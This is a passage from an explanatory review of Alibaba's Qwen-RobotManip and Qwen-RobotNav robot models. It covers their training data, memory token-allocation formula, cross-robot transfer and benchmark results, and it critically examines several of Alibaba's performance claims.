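To counter this decline, the team mixed other data into the fine-tuning. Ordinary images and text, at 10% of the mixture, slowed the decline. The team then added robot recordings from other simulators and similar real robots until these made up three quarters of the robot data. With this mixture, the score kept improving as training continued. One likely reason is that the added recordings pair a much wider range of scenes with different instructions, so the image alone no longer predicts the movement.

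In the final comparison, the full mixture raised the RoboTwin-IF score from 71.6% to 75.8%. Images and text alone raised it to 73.1%. They also raised the LIBERO-Plus success rate with reworded instructions from 86.9% to 93.9%, but made no difference on Clean2Rand's hardest setting, where the instructions don't change. The team left the remedy out of its main results so that every model was fine-tuned in the usual way.

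The team says the mixture works only if the model measures gripper movements along the camera's axes. Without that method, the RoboTwin-IF score was 35.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0% with the mixture. These results support the camera-based method over the one alternative the team tried, but they don't rule out other ways of combining the data. The 0.0% score could also mean that something else went wrong in that run.

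### Moving to a different robot

RoboTwin-XE, the team's second new benchmark, tests models on robot arms that weren't used in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned each model on demonstrations from a simulated AgileX ALOHA, a common two-armed research robot, then replaced the arms with three other kinds and applied all the scene changes from Clean2Rand. The cameras stayed where they were, and the new grippers started in the same positions as the old ones. Success rates are in percent.

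| Model and type of control | ARX-X5 | UR5 | Franka Panda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, joint angles | 24.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 9.2 |
| π0.5, end-effector | 11.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, joint angles | 37.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, end-effector | 42.9 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 23.9 |

Alibaba Cloud describes 23.9% as three times the next best result. The technical report gives a ratio of 3.2, based on the 7.5% that π0.5 achieved with end-effector control. But π0.5 achieved 9.2% with joint angles, and a user would presumably choose the method that works best. The ratio is 2.6 when calculated from the 9.2% result.

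The results still favour the camera-based method. On the UR5, switching from joint angles to end-effector control raised Qwen-RobotManip's success rate from 4.1% to 22.8%. End-effector control also helped π0.5 on the UR5, but it more than halved its success rate on the ARX-X5, the arm most similar to the one in the demonstrations.

The team calls this zero-shot transfer to unseen robots, but that is true only of the fine-tuning data. Qwen-RobotManip's pretraining data included real recordings from Franka and UR5 arms, including about 500 hours from DROID, a dataset collected entirely on Franka Pandas. The Franka was still the hardest of the three, which the team attributes to its extra joint and longer reach. For now, someone who changes the arm on a robot will probably need to collect new demonstrations.

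Qwen-RobotManip may need only a few demonstrations on a new robot to apply skills learned on another, judging by a trial on real hardware. The team fine-tuned one model on 6,000 demonstrations from CobotMagic, AgileX's version of the ALOHA, and 130 from a robot with ARX arms. It then gave the ARX robot four tasks for which it had no ARX demonstrations: stacking plates, stacking blocks, putting fruit on a particular plate and dropping paper balls into a bucket. The CobotMagic data included the related skills. The model succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts (55%).

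The team repeated this trial with two versions of the model that each lacked part of the common format for movements. One joined each robot's numbers together without giving every quantity a fixed place, and succeeded in 7.5% of attempts. The other kept the fixed places but didn't use the camera's axes, and succeeded in 12.5%. Every success by either version was on the fruit task. The difference between these results and the full model's is too large to be luck, so the common format seems to help skills carry over. The team didn't include π0.5 in this trial, so we can't tell from it whether Qwen-RobotManip transfers skills better than its rivals.

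### Trials on real arms

The team got its best results on real hardware with the CobotMagic robot, after fine-tuning on 22.9 hours of demonstrations. Across seven familiar tasks, with five attempts at each, Qwen-RobotManip succeeded 31 times out of 35, compared with 15 for π0.5 and 7 for StarVLA. Qwen-RobotManip put a block in a drawer and stacked three blocks on every attempt, while the other two models failed every attempt at both tasks. Its weakest task was fitting a disc into a slot, which it did in two of five attempts.

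The team then tried four tasks in altered conditions, with ten attempts each. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

| Task | What changed | Qwen-RobotManip | π0.5 | StarVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the named objects in a basket | Clutter, new objects | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Stack the left or right bowl on the other | Clutter, new objects | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Put a named tool on a towel | Clutter, small new objects | 6 | 0 | 0 |
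| Put a banana on a towel | Flashing disco light | 9 | 6 | 0 |

In total, Qwen-RobotManip succeeded 35 times out of 40, against 15 for π0.5. Its success rate of 87.5% is almost the same as the 88.6% on familiar tasks, but the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of the changes, because the two sets contain different tasks, and putting a banana on a towel is easier than fitting a disc into a slot.

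These samples are small. If the 35 familiar attempts were independent tries at one task, 31 successes would be reasonably consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from roughly 74% to 95% (the 95% confidence interval). The same calculation for π0.5's 15 successes out of 35 gives about 28% to 59%. The two intervals don't overlap, so Qwen-RobotManip was very probably better on these tasks. For a single task the range is much wider, and five successes out of five are compatible with a rate as low as 57%. These intervals account only for chance variation between attempts, not for the Qwen team's choice of tasks.

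The margins were narrower when the models had little fine-tuning data. The team fine-tuned each model on 130 demonstrations from the ARX robot, 50 for unscrewing a bottle cap and 20 for each of four other tasks. It scored each stage of a task separately over ten attempts. The table gives the average success rate across the stages, in percent, and the number of attempts that completed the last stage.

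| Task | Qwen-RobotManip, stages | π0.5, stages | Qwen-RobotManip, finished | π0.5, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away three fruits | 56.7 | 53.3 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Put two blocks in a drawer | 37.5 | 25.0 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fold a towel | 30.0 | 20.0 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Insert a screw | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 53.3 | 40.0 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

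Qwen-RobotManip finished 12 of 50 attempts and π0.5 finished 6. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. No model completed a screw insertion, and Qwen-RobotManip got as far as passing the screw from one hand to the other only twice.

This may be the most relevant test for a buyer. The Qwen team argues that a robot model's value depends on how well it adapts to a handful of demonstrations from someone's own workshop. By that standard, Qwen-RobotManip is probably somewhat better than π0.5, but neither would be dependable after 20 demonstrations. The much higher scores on CobotMagic came after nearly 23 hours of demonstrations, but the robots and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap more data would close.

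The team acknowledges that most of its tests in unfamiliar conditions are simulated and calls for broader trials on real robots. It also says that much of the training data, which it made by replacing human hands in videos with robot arms, contains errors in the movements and the edited images. Finally, it names speed as a limitation. Qwen-RobotManip predicts movements in fixed-length chunks and takes time to calculate each one, so it is poorly suited to tasks that need a reaction within a fraction of a second, such as catching a slipping mug.

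## How does Qwen-RobotNav choose a path and decide what to remember?

For every task, Qwen-RobotNav predicts eight waypoints from an instruction and camera images. The hard part is deciding which images to use. A robot with four cameras can collect hundreds of images on one trip, too many to process in detail at every step, and different tasks depend on different images. The Qwen team uses a formula to divide a limited number of tokens among the images, and the formula's settings can change while the robot is working.

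### Eight waypoints for every task

The team built Qwen-RobotNav on the versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL merges every two-by-two block of image patches into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A small four-layer output network converts the model's final result into 24 numbers, three for each of eight waypoints: distance ahead (*x*), distance to the side (*y*) and heading.

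In the standard simulated training data, a robot either moves forward 0.25 metres or turns 15 degrees at each step. If it should go half a metre and then turn left, the waypoints start like this:

(0.25, 0, 0°), (0.5, 0, 0°), (0.5, 0, 15°), (0.5, 0, 30°)

Eight steps straight ahead cover only 2 metres, so a long route takes many predictions. The waypoints don't specify how wheels or legs should move, so the robot needs its own controller for that.

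A car covers much more ground in eight waypoints than an indoor robot does, so the team rescaled the waypoints, as it did with Qwen-RobotManip's movements, using separate factors for each dataset.

### Different tasks need different images

Qwen3-VL uses one token for each 32-by-32-pixel area of an image, according to a formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well models read long texts presented as images. An ordinary 640-by-480-pixel image therefore takes 300 tokens. After 50 steps, a robot with four cameras has 200 images, or 60,000 tokens. The Qwen team trained Qwen-RobotNav with only 2,048 to 4,096 tokens for all images combined, which would leave 10 to 20 tokens for each of the 200.

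Suppose the instruction is "leave the bedroom, pass the piano and stop at the second door after it". Once the piano is out of view, an old image may be the only evidence that the robot has passed it. If the instruction is to follow a man in a blue T-shirt, the robot needs to know where he is now, so old images are mostly a distraction. To find a mug, the robot needs a record of the rooms it has already searched, but when the mug comes into view, the latest images matter most.

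Earlier navigation models used fixed rules to decide which images to keep. According to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, ABot-N0 keeps only a window of recent images, and NavFoM picks images evenly from the whole trip, but the description of NavFoM seems to be wrong. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced NavFoM, describes a "forgetting curve" that makes recent images more likely to be kept, within a token budget. Jiazhao Zhang, the first author of that paper, is also a project lead on Qwen-RobotNav.

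So neither the token budget nor the preference for recent images was new. But NavFoM has only two levels of detail for navigation images, 64 tokens for a current image and 4 for an older one. Qwen-RobotNav can give an image any number of tokens between a minimum and a maximum, and it has more adjustable settings.

### Dividing the tokens

The table lists the settings. A frame here means the images from all cameras at one time step.

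| Setting | What it controls | Values in training |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget, *B* | Tokens for all images together | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Recency factor, *γ* | How strongly the formula favours new frames | 1 to 3 |
| Camera weights | The importance of each camera | 1.5 to 2.5 for the front camera, for example |
| Choice of frames | Frames from the whole trip or only the latest | Each option half the time |
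| Minimum per image | The fewest tokens an image can get | 1 to 8 |
| Maximum per image | The most tokens an image can get | 128 to 256 |

The software first selects the frames. It then gives each selected frame a weight based on its place in the sequence. If there are *n* frames, numbered from *t* = 0 for the oldest to *t* = *n* − 1 for the newest, the weight is:

weight = exp(*γt* / (*n* − 1))

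With one camera, three frames, *γ* = 2, a budget of 300 tokens and no minimum or maximum, the weights are *e*⁰ = 1, *e*¹ ≈ 2.72 and *e*² ≈ 7.39, which add up to 11.11. The oldest image gets 300 × 1 / 11.11 ≈ 27 tokens, the middle one gets 73 and the newest gets 200.

The software then resizes each image to match its number of tokens. At a 4:3 width-to-height ratio, the oldest image would be about 192 by 144 pixels and the newest about 523 by 392. A piano would probably still be recognizable in the smaller image, but a door number might not be.

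With *γ* = 0, every frame would have the same weight. With *γ* = 3, the newest frame would have about 20 times the weight of the oldest. This ratio depends only on *γ*, not on the number of frames or how much time they cover.

If the robot also has a side camera with half the front camera's weight, the software multiplies each frame's weight by its camera's weight and divides the same 300 tokens among the six images.

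| Frame | Front camera (weight 2) | Side camera (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 18 | 9 |
| Middle | 49 | 24 |
| Newest | 133 | 67 |

The front camera gets 200 tokens in total and the side camera gets 100. In an example with four cameras, the front has a weight of 2, each side has 1 and the back has 0.5, because the front view contains most of the information about obstacles and open paths.

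The minimum and maximum change these results. With a minimum of 4 tokens, the software in the one-camera example would first give 4 to each image and then divide the other 288 by weight, giving about 30, 74 and 196. With a maximum of 128 and no minimum, it would cut the newest image from 200 tokens to 128 and divide the remaining 72 between the other two by weight, giving about 46, 126 and 128.

These examples use a very small budget. With the budgets used in training, three images from one camera would all reach the maximum, so the recency factor would make no difference. Using up a training budget takes between 8 and 32 images, depending on the settings. On a robot with a single camera, the choice of frames can therefore matter more than the recency factor early in a trip.

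The limits matter much sooner with four cameras. In *NavGPT-3*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the formula for their own navigation model, with a budget of 3,072 tokens, between 4 and 196 tokens per image, *γ* = 2 and the camera weights above. From the fourth frame onward, the budget is too small to give every image the maximum. At 16 frames, the formula gives about 181 tokens to the newest front image and 10 to the oldest back image, shrinking that back image to roughly 117 by 88 pixels.

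### Old images can matter more than new ones

The formula takes into account when and where the robot took an image, but not what the image shows. If a robot waits in a corridor for an elevator, its newest images may be almost identical, yet they get the most tokens. The one image of the piano gets smaller as it ages and can drop out of the selection.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a score for visual change. Their software compares a small version of each image with the previous one from the same camera. If the pixels differ on average by 4% of their full range, the score is 0.2, which cuts the image's weight to a fifth. The first image from each camera gets a full score of 1.

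They trained models with and without this score on three mixtures of data, then tested them on R2R-CE and RxR-CE, two simulated benchmarks for following directions. For models with 8 billion parameters, the score raised the success rate in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For models with 4 billion parameters, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.7 points. Differences of about a point could be due to chance, but the overall pattern suggests that the original formula wastes some tokens on images that add little.

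These experiments used a reconstruction of Qwen-RobotNav's formula in a different model, so they don't show how much Qwen-RobotNav itself would gain. They also aren't fully independent, because Gengze Zhou was also a project lead on Qwen-RobotNav. The Qwen team calls its formula a heuristic and expects that a more principled method could do better.

### Training with random settings

The team trained Qwen-RobotNav with settings drawn at random for each example, within the ranges in the table. A model trained with only one group of settings might work badly with any other. For example, a model that had always received large recent images and tiny old ones might make poor use of a large old image. The random settings are meant to let a user, or a planning model in charge of the robot, change the settings during a trip without retraining the model.

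The team tested the finished model with 4 billion parameters at different settings on 500 R2R-CE trips. With *γ* = 2, raising the budget from 2,048 to 4,608 tokens increased the success rate from 70.8% to 74.6%, or 19 more successful trips. In a separate test with a budget of 3,072 tokens, the success rate was highest at *γ* = 3. The model kept working with settings slightly outside its training ranges, which supports the claim that it can handle changing settings. But the team didn't compare it with a model trained on fixed settings, so the tests don't show whether randomizing the settings during training helped. They also covered only one kind of task, so they can't confirm that tracking and searching need different settings.

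### Labels in ordinary words

Qwen-RobotNav uses ordinary words to mark which camera and time step each image's tokens came from. The language model's input starts with "Time step 0", then "Front View" and the tokens of that image, then "Front Right View" and the next image, and so on. The next time step repeats the sequence, starting with "Time step 1".

In its earlier training, Qwen3-VL learned what words such as "front" and "left" mean. The team also tried describing cameras by angle, such as "right 90 degrees", but names worked slightly better. NavFoM instead uses special learned tokens for the time and the camera angle. Zhang and colleagues found those tokens more reliable than the alternatives they tried, so it isn't clear that plain words are better in general. Plain words do have the practical advantage of needing no new parts in the model.

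The instructions to the model also name the type of robot. They begin "Imagine you are a robot programmed for navigation tasks" for an indoor robot, and use "a car programmed for autonomous driving" for a car. The team says that supporting a drone or another new machine requires only a new description. The model's structure doesn't need to change, but the team doesn't show that a description alone is enough to fly a drone. Labels such as "Front View" also don't give the camera's height or field of view. To prepare the model for differences in both, the team varied the simulated cameras' height from 0.5 to 1.5 metres and their field of view from 90 to 120 degrees.

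Qwen-RobotNav has the same structure as Qwen3-VL except for the small output network, but its weights are different because the team trained the whole model.

### What the 15.6 million samples contain

Most samples cover a single moment on a trip and contain the instruction, the images so far and the correct next eight waypoints. The table gives approximate numbers.

| Type of data | Samples, in millions |
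|---|---|
| Following directions | 5.63 |
| Driving a car | 3.22 |
| Searching for an object | 2.00 |
| Following a person | 1.49 |
| Going to a given point | 0.98 |
| Trips in AI-generated videos | 0.04 |
| Images and text, without waypoints | 2.24 |

The samples come from a much smaller number of separate trips. Those for following directions come from about 30,000 trips through simulated copies of real buildings, an average of almost 190 samples per trip. The team used many moments from each trip, repeated them with one camera and with four, and had a language model reword each instruction in three ways. The driving samples also include several versions of the same drive, only some of which include information about the car's speed or recent path.

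The direction-following trips come from the training portions of R2R-CE and RxR-CE. Qwen-RobotNav's results on those benchmarks are therefore not zero-shot, even though the team did no extra fine-tuning for them.

Tasks that give the model a target point teach it basic movement without complicated language. Some targets are almost straight ahead, some are behind nearby furniture, and the largest group is 6 to 10 metres away, often in another room. A further 62,000 samples use simple commands such as "Turn left 90 degrees". The team gradually shortened the steps over the last 1.5 metres before a target so that the model would learn to stop smoothly. It also kept only 45% of the forward steps in this group, because otherwise the model would get far more practice at going straight than at turning or stopping.

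For the smallest group of data, a language model wrote scenes and matching instructions, and a video generator turned them into clips of about five seconds, as if filmed by a moving robot. Other software removed poor clips and estimated the camera's path, which supplied the waypoints. The team could therefore include scenes such as hospitals and parks without needing a 3D model of each, but the clips make up less than 0.3% of the data.

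### Search paths from the skeleton of a floor plan

Simulators can easily calculate the shortest path to an object. But a robot looking for a mug doesn't know where it is, so a direct path is a poor example of a search. The team instead made paths that explore the building:

1. Software marks the parts of the floor plan where a robot can move.
2. It thins these areas to a line one pixel wide, which runs down the middle of rooms and corridors. This is the skeleton.
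3. It picks a random start and a random goal, then follows the skeleton. At each junction it picks a branch at random, and at a dead end it turns back and tries another.
4. It smooths the path and places a point every 0.25 metres.

At the end of the path, the simulated robot turns in a random direction, and a VLM checks the view for an object the robot could reach. If the VLM finds one, such as a lamp, the instruction becomes "find and reach the lamp". Otherwise the team discards the path. Because the VLM can name anything it recognizes, the data aren't limited to a fixed list of objects.

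The skeleton keeps the robot away from walls, and the dead ends give it practice at turning back. But the model learns to search thoroughly rather than efficiently, which the team says is why its routes were long in one search benchmark. A person looking for a mug would probably try the kitchen first, though the choice of branch in these paths doesn't depend on the object.

Random branches could also cause problems for the output network. It gives one direct answer instead of starting from noise, so it may aim between a left and a right branch, possibly into a wall. New predictions along the way may solve the problem, because a robot that has turned slightly to one side gets images that favour that side. The team doesn't report testing this.

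### Simulator images that look like photographs

Simulated rooms often have blurry textures and unnatural light, so a model that learns only from them may do worse with a real camera. The team used Qwen-Image-Edit, Alibaba's image-editing model, to make the simulator images look like photographs. They told it to keep each room's layout, because the original waypoints stay correct only if the walls and furniture don't change. If the editor removed a chair that the path goes around, the path would contain a detour for no visible reason. The team shows examples in which the layout stays the same but doesn't give an error rate.

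### Images and text, and the cost of training

The last 15% or so of the data has no waypoints. About a million samples are general exercises, such as answering questions about a picture or finding a named object in it. Another 873,000 are about navigation, with a VLM's descriptions of the trip so far, the current views, the progress through the instruction and the reason for the next move. The remaining 362,000 are trips in which the model picks the next position from several marked options.

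According to the team, models trained only on paths tend to repeat learned sequences of movements and lose their general understanding of scenes. This resembles the loss of language skills in Qwen-RobotManip's fine-tuning, but the team doesn't report Qwen-RobotNav's scores with and without the extra data. The closest evidence, from Zhou and colleagues, is mixed. When they added questions about navigation to their training data, success on R2R-CE rose, but their larger model's success on RxR-CE fell from 70.5% to 68.4%. Later, adding object-finding exercises and other data raised R2R-CE success by more than 5 points for both model sizes. This also increased the total amount of data by two thirds, which may explain the gain instead of the type of data.

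Training the version with 8 billion parameters took 2,816 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 15 days on a server with eight of them. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, that would cost about $8,400. The figure is low because the team started from Qwen3-VL, which was already trained. It excludes the cost of training Qwen3-VL, and probably also the cost of simulating the trips and editing the images.

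## How well does Qwen-RobotNav navigate, alone and under a planning model?

In the Qwen team's tests, Qwen-RobotNav had the highest success rates at following directions. It usually found the object it was looking for, but took long routes. It followed people closely but completed fewer tracking episodes than several rivals. It drove well only when it was given the car's recent path. Under a planning model, it helped answer questions about unfamiliar buildings more accurately than most earlier systems, but the tests don't separate its contribution to that gain from the planner's.

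The scores the team highlights come from two versions of the model, with 4 billion (4B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters.

| Task | Measure | Score | Version | Closest rival in the team's tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short directions (R2R-CE) | Success, % | 72.1 | 8B | 69.5 (OmniNav) |
| Long directions (RxR-CE) | Success, % | 76.5 | 8B | 73.6 (OmniNav) |
| Object search (HM3D) | Success, % | 75.6 | 4B | 73.7 (Uni-NaVid, on an older version) |
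| Following a person (EVT-Bench) | Tracking rate, % | 90.0 | 4B | 87.6 (ABot-N0) |
| Driving (NAVSIM) | Score out of 100 | 91.4 | 4B | 91.1 (ReflectDrive) |

### Following directions

R2R-CE and RxR-CE test whether a simulated robot can follow directions in a building it hasn't trained in. The robot succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. R2R-CE has 1,839 trips and RxR-CE has 3,669 in English, according to *GlanceNav* (2026).

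A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also takes the route into account. *ReMemNav* (2026) gives the formula for *N* trips:

SPL = (1 / *N*) Σ *S* × *L* / max(*P*, *L*)

*S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *L* is the shortest possible distance, and *P* is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that travels 20 metres to reach a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5. The table shows both measures as percentages.

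| Model | Cameras | R2R-CE success | R2R-CE SPL | RxR-CE success | RxR-CE SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav 8B | All round | 72.1 | 66.6 | 76.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen-RobotNav 4B | All round | 69.5 | 63.6 | 75.2 | 65.0 |
| OmniNav | All round | 69.5 | 66.1 | 73.6 | 62.0 |
| AstraNav-World | All round | 67.9 | 65.4 | 72.9 | 61.5 |
| ABot-N0 | All round | 66.4 | 63.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 |
| NavFoM | All round | 61.7 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 56.2 |
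| Qwen-RobotNav 8B | One | 65.7 | 59.6 | 73.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-RobotNav 4B | One | 66.9 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| DualVLN | One | 64.3 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 51.8 |

In its discussion, the team stresses Qwen-RobotNav's leads over NavFoM of 10.4 points on R2R-CE and 12.1 on RxR-CE. OmniNav trails by only 2.6 and 2.9 points. Chance could explain the 2.6-point gap on R2R-CE, which has 1,839 trips, but the RxR-CE gap is probably real because that test has twice as many. The clearest lead is on RxR-CE with a single camera, where the 8B version beat DualVLN by 12 points. DualVLN still matched the intended RxR-CE routes as closely as Qwen-RobotNav did, and on R2R-CE it ended slightly nearer the goal on average.

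Some trips failed because the robot reached the goal but didn't stop there. With all-round cameras, the 8B version came within 3 metres of the goal on 78.5% of R2R-CE trips, but on about 6% of all trips it got that close and then stopped somewhere else. The 500-trip test of memory settings also showed a difference between getting near the goal and stopping there. With the strongest preference for recent images, the robot got near the goal on 82.6% of trips, up from 78.8% with the weakest, but its success rate had already started to dip. Sharper recent images may therefore help the robot reach the area more than they help it decide where to stop.

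Qwen-RobotNav also led on VLNVerse, which simulates the robot's physical movement and isn't among the listed sources of training data. The 8B version succeeded on 63.8% of trips with detailed directions, compared with 51.6% for NavFoM. With brief directions that leave out the steps, it succeeded on 46.6%, compared with 38.0% for NavFoM.

On VLN-PE, another test with simulated physics, Qwen-RobotNav succeeded on 65.5% of trips, compared with 60.4% for its closest rival, InternVLA-N1. But the robot fell on about 4% of trips under Qwen-RobotNav and on less than 0.5% under InternVLA-N1. The team doesn't discuss the falls, which would matter on a legged robot even if a separate controller partly caused them.

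General models are catching up on these tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) reported success rates of 80% on R2R and 82% on RxR for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, though on samples of only 100 trips each.

### Searching for objects

In the HM3D and MP3D tests, the robot gets the name of an object, such as a chair, and has to find one in an unfamiliar building. HM3D is stricter than the tests that give the robot directions, because the robot has to stop within 1 metre of the object, according to *NavProbe* (2026). Scores are in percent.

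| Model | MP3D success | HM3D success | MP3D SPL | HM3D SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav 4B | 52.2 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-RobotNav 8B | 48.8 | 71.2 | 17.7 | 33.0 |
| Uni-NaVid | – | 73.7 | – | 37.1 |
| CogNav | 46.6 | 72.5 | 16.1 | 26.2 |
| WMNav | 45.4 | 58.1 | 17.2 | 31.2 |

The MP3D result is impressive because Qwen-RobotNav uses only ordinary images, while CogNav and WMNav also use depth sensors or measurements of the robot's own movement.

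The HM3D comparison is weaker because the team tested Qwen-RobotNav on version 2 of the benchmark but took its rivals' scores from version 1. The team calls version 2 harder because of its larger pool of scenes, but *ReMemNav* describes it as having better object labels and geometry, which could make it easier. The team also says earlier work reports results only on version 1, but *ApexNav* (2025) had already compared several systems on version 2.

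Qwen-RobotNav's 75.6% may have been a record only briefly, if at all. *HAM-VLN* (2026), published a month later, reached 79.7% without any training for navigation. The previous best for such systems was 3.5 points lower, and therefore 76.2%.

HM3D-OVON tests a wider range of object names. The 4B version of Qwen-RobotNav found 57.7% of objects whose names appear in the benchmark's training set, 60.1% of those with synonyms for such names, and 53.1% of those with new names. ABot-N0 scored 55.3%, 55.4% and 54.0%, slightly ahead only on new names. ABot-N0 had all-round cameras, while Qwen-RobotNav had only a front camera and had to turn to look around.

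Qwen-RobotNav's routes were much less efficient than ABot-N0's, with SPL scores of 21 to 25 against 31 to 33. On HM3D, the 4B version averaged about 0.4 per successful search, the score for a path 2.5 times as long as the shortest one. A robot that doesn't know where the object is can't avoid some detours, and training on room-by-room paths probably adds to them.

### Following a person

In EVT-Bench, the robot uses one camera to follow a person who matches a description. The tracking rate measures how consistently the robot keeps up with the person, and the success rate is the share of whole episodes that succeed. All figures are percentages.

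| Model | Tracking rate | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav 4B | 90.0 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-RobotNav 8B | 89.7 | 78.6 | 5.7 |
| ABot-N0 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 8.5 |
| TrackVLA++ | 81.0 | 86.0 | 2.1 |
| TrackVLA | 78.6 | 85.1 | 1.7 |
| NavFoM | 80.5 | 85.0 | – |

Alibaba advertises tracking rate, on which Qwen-RobotNav comes first. On success rate, it is 6 to 9 points behind all four rivals in the table. It also collides about three times as often as the specialist trackers TrackVLA and TrackVLA++.

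The team says ABot-N0 and TrackVLA++ do better because they were optimised for tracking. That doesn't explain ABot-N0's result well, since the team elsewhere describes it, like NavFoM, as a general navigation model. The team also suggests, but doesn't test, that training on many tasks made Qwen-RobotNav more cautious about declaring an episode successful.

### Driving a car

NAVSIM scores planned driving paths from 0 to 100 by combining safety, staying on the road surface, comfort and progress. Human drivers score 94.8. The 4B version scored 91.4 and the 8B version 90.9, close to ReflectDrive at 91.1 and ReCogDrive at 90.8.

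For these scores, the team gave the model the car's true path over the previous three frames. Without it, both versions fell to 79.5, below NavFoM's 84.3. Real cars can measure their own movement, so the input is realistic, but the comparison is fair only if the other models had similar information. The team's table doesn't show which ones did.

AlpaSim is a much tougher test for Qwen-RobotNav because the model has to keep driving in a simulator it didn't train in. Over 920 scenarios, the 8B version scored 0.17, had an at-fault close encounter in 22% of scenarios, and left the road in 27%. Alpamayo-R1-10B, which its developers designed for this kind of test, scored 0.72, had an at-fault close encounter in 4%, and left the road in 16%. Qwen-RobotNav can produce plausible driving paths, but it is nowhere near safe enough to drive a car by itself.

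### Do more parameters and more tasks help?

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* describes steady improvement from 2 to 8 billion parameters, but its results tables contain no scores for the 2B version, and the 8B model does not always beat the 4B. The 8B model scored 2.6 points higher than the 4B on R2R-CE with all-round cameras and more than 5 points higher on VLNVerse's brief directions. It scored 3.4 points lower on MP3D and 4.4 lower on HM3D, and was slightly worse on NAVSIM. Extra parameters seem to help with language more than with searching or driving. For finding objects, the 4B model would be the better choice, and it also takes less compute to run.

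The team also says that training on all the tasks together develops spatial skills that carry over from one task to another. Testing this would require a model trained on a single task, such as object search, and the team doesn't report one. The closest experiment varied the amount of navigation data from an eighth of the total to all of it. More data helped most with following long directions and driving, while tracking performance levelled off early. Because the experiment didn't isolate the tasks, it can't show whether data from one, such as driving, improves another, such as object search. The team's explanation for the tracking results suggests that joint training may also have drawbacks.

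### A search for a mug, with a planner in charge

For open-ended requests, Qwen3.6-Plus acts as a planner above Qwen-RobotNav. For each stage of a task, the planner sends Qwen-RobotNav a sub-goal in words, a task mode and memory settings. The modes are following directions, going to a point, searching for an object and tracking. The planner usually changes only the token budget, the recency factor and the choice of frames in the memory settings.

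The team uses a search for a mug as an example:

1. The planner sends the sub-goal "Search the kitchen area for a mug" in object-search mode. For a broad search like this, it can choose a large token budget and images from the whole trip.
2. Qwen-RobotNav drives the robot into the kitchen, past the countertop and the dining table.
3. Connecting software condenses the trip into a short record: the places checked, the landmarks (a sink, a countertop and a round table), the result ("target not found"), and the numbers of two key frames, 18 and 31.
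4. A notebook entry at step 47 notes that the kitchen contained no visible mug. It also lists a shelf in the corridor, which appeared in frame 12, as a place still worth checking.

The example stops there, but the planner has other tools it could use next. It could retrieve frame 12, run an object detector on it and send the robot to the shelf. Once the mug came into view, the planner could switch to navigating to a point, using only the latest images, for the final approach.

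The short records keep the planner from filling its context, the amount of material it can process at once. Sending every image from the drive would fill it quickly, while a bare report of failure wouldn't show which rooms to rule out. Conclusions in the notebook remain even when the system condenses older parts of the conversation, and later entries can correct earlier ones.

A wrong entry in the notebook could still make the search much longer. If the mug was behind a kettle and the notebook lists the kitchen as searched, the planner may send the robot everywhere else first. Rechecking the saved frames would help only if one of them shows the mug.

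### Answering questions about a building

The team tested the two-level system on embodied question answering, in which a robot explores an unfamiliar place to answer a question such as "Is the kitchen tap on?" HM-EQA and MT-HM3D both have multiple-choice questions, but those in MT-HM3D involve several objects or rooms. EXPRESS-Bench has open-ended questions, and a language model grades the answers. Steps are given as a share of the maximum allowed, and lower is better.

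| System | HM-EQA, % correct | HM-EQA, steps | MT-HM3D, % correct | MT-HM3D, steps | EXPRESS-Bench, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus with Qwen-RobotNav | 76.7 | 0.15 | 54.4 | 0.19 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen-RobotNav | 74.1 | 0.17 | 52.1 | 0.22 | 77.7 |
| FAST-EQA | 69.2 | 0.65 | 50.5 | 0.52 | 68.7 |
| Graph-EQA | 63.5 | 0.20 | 45.6 | 0.45 | – |
| Memory-EQA | 61.4 | 0.40 | 43.1 | 0.41 | – |

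Alibaba advertises relative improvements over FAST-EQA of 10.8% on HM-EQA and 15.4% on EXPRESS-Bench. In percentage points, the gain is 7.5 on HM-EQA (76.7 versus 69.2) and about 10.6 on EXPRESS-Bench, where FAST-EQA scored 68.7.

The claim of 77% fewer steps also uses FAST-EQA as the baseline, comparing 0.15 with 0.65 on HM-EQA. Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAST-EQA* that their system explores longer to get more accurate answers, and it took the most steps of any system in the comparison. Compared with Graph-EQA, the rival that took the fewest steps, the reduction is 25%. Even that figure is uncertain, because the Qwen team converts its robot's movements into "equivalent steps" without giving a formula.

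Alibaba's claimed record on MT-HM3D doesn't hold up. *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025), which introduced both the benchmark and Memory-EQA, lists 55.1% for Memory-EQA with GPT-4o, slightly above Alibaba's 54.4%. The Qwen team lists only 43.1% for Memory-EQA. The two systems are best regarded as tied on accuracy, although Alibaba's used less than half as many steps.

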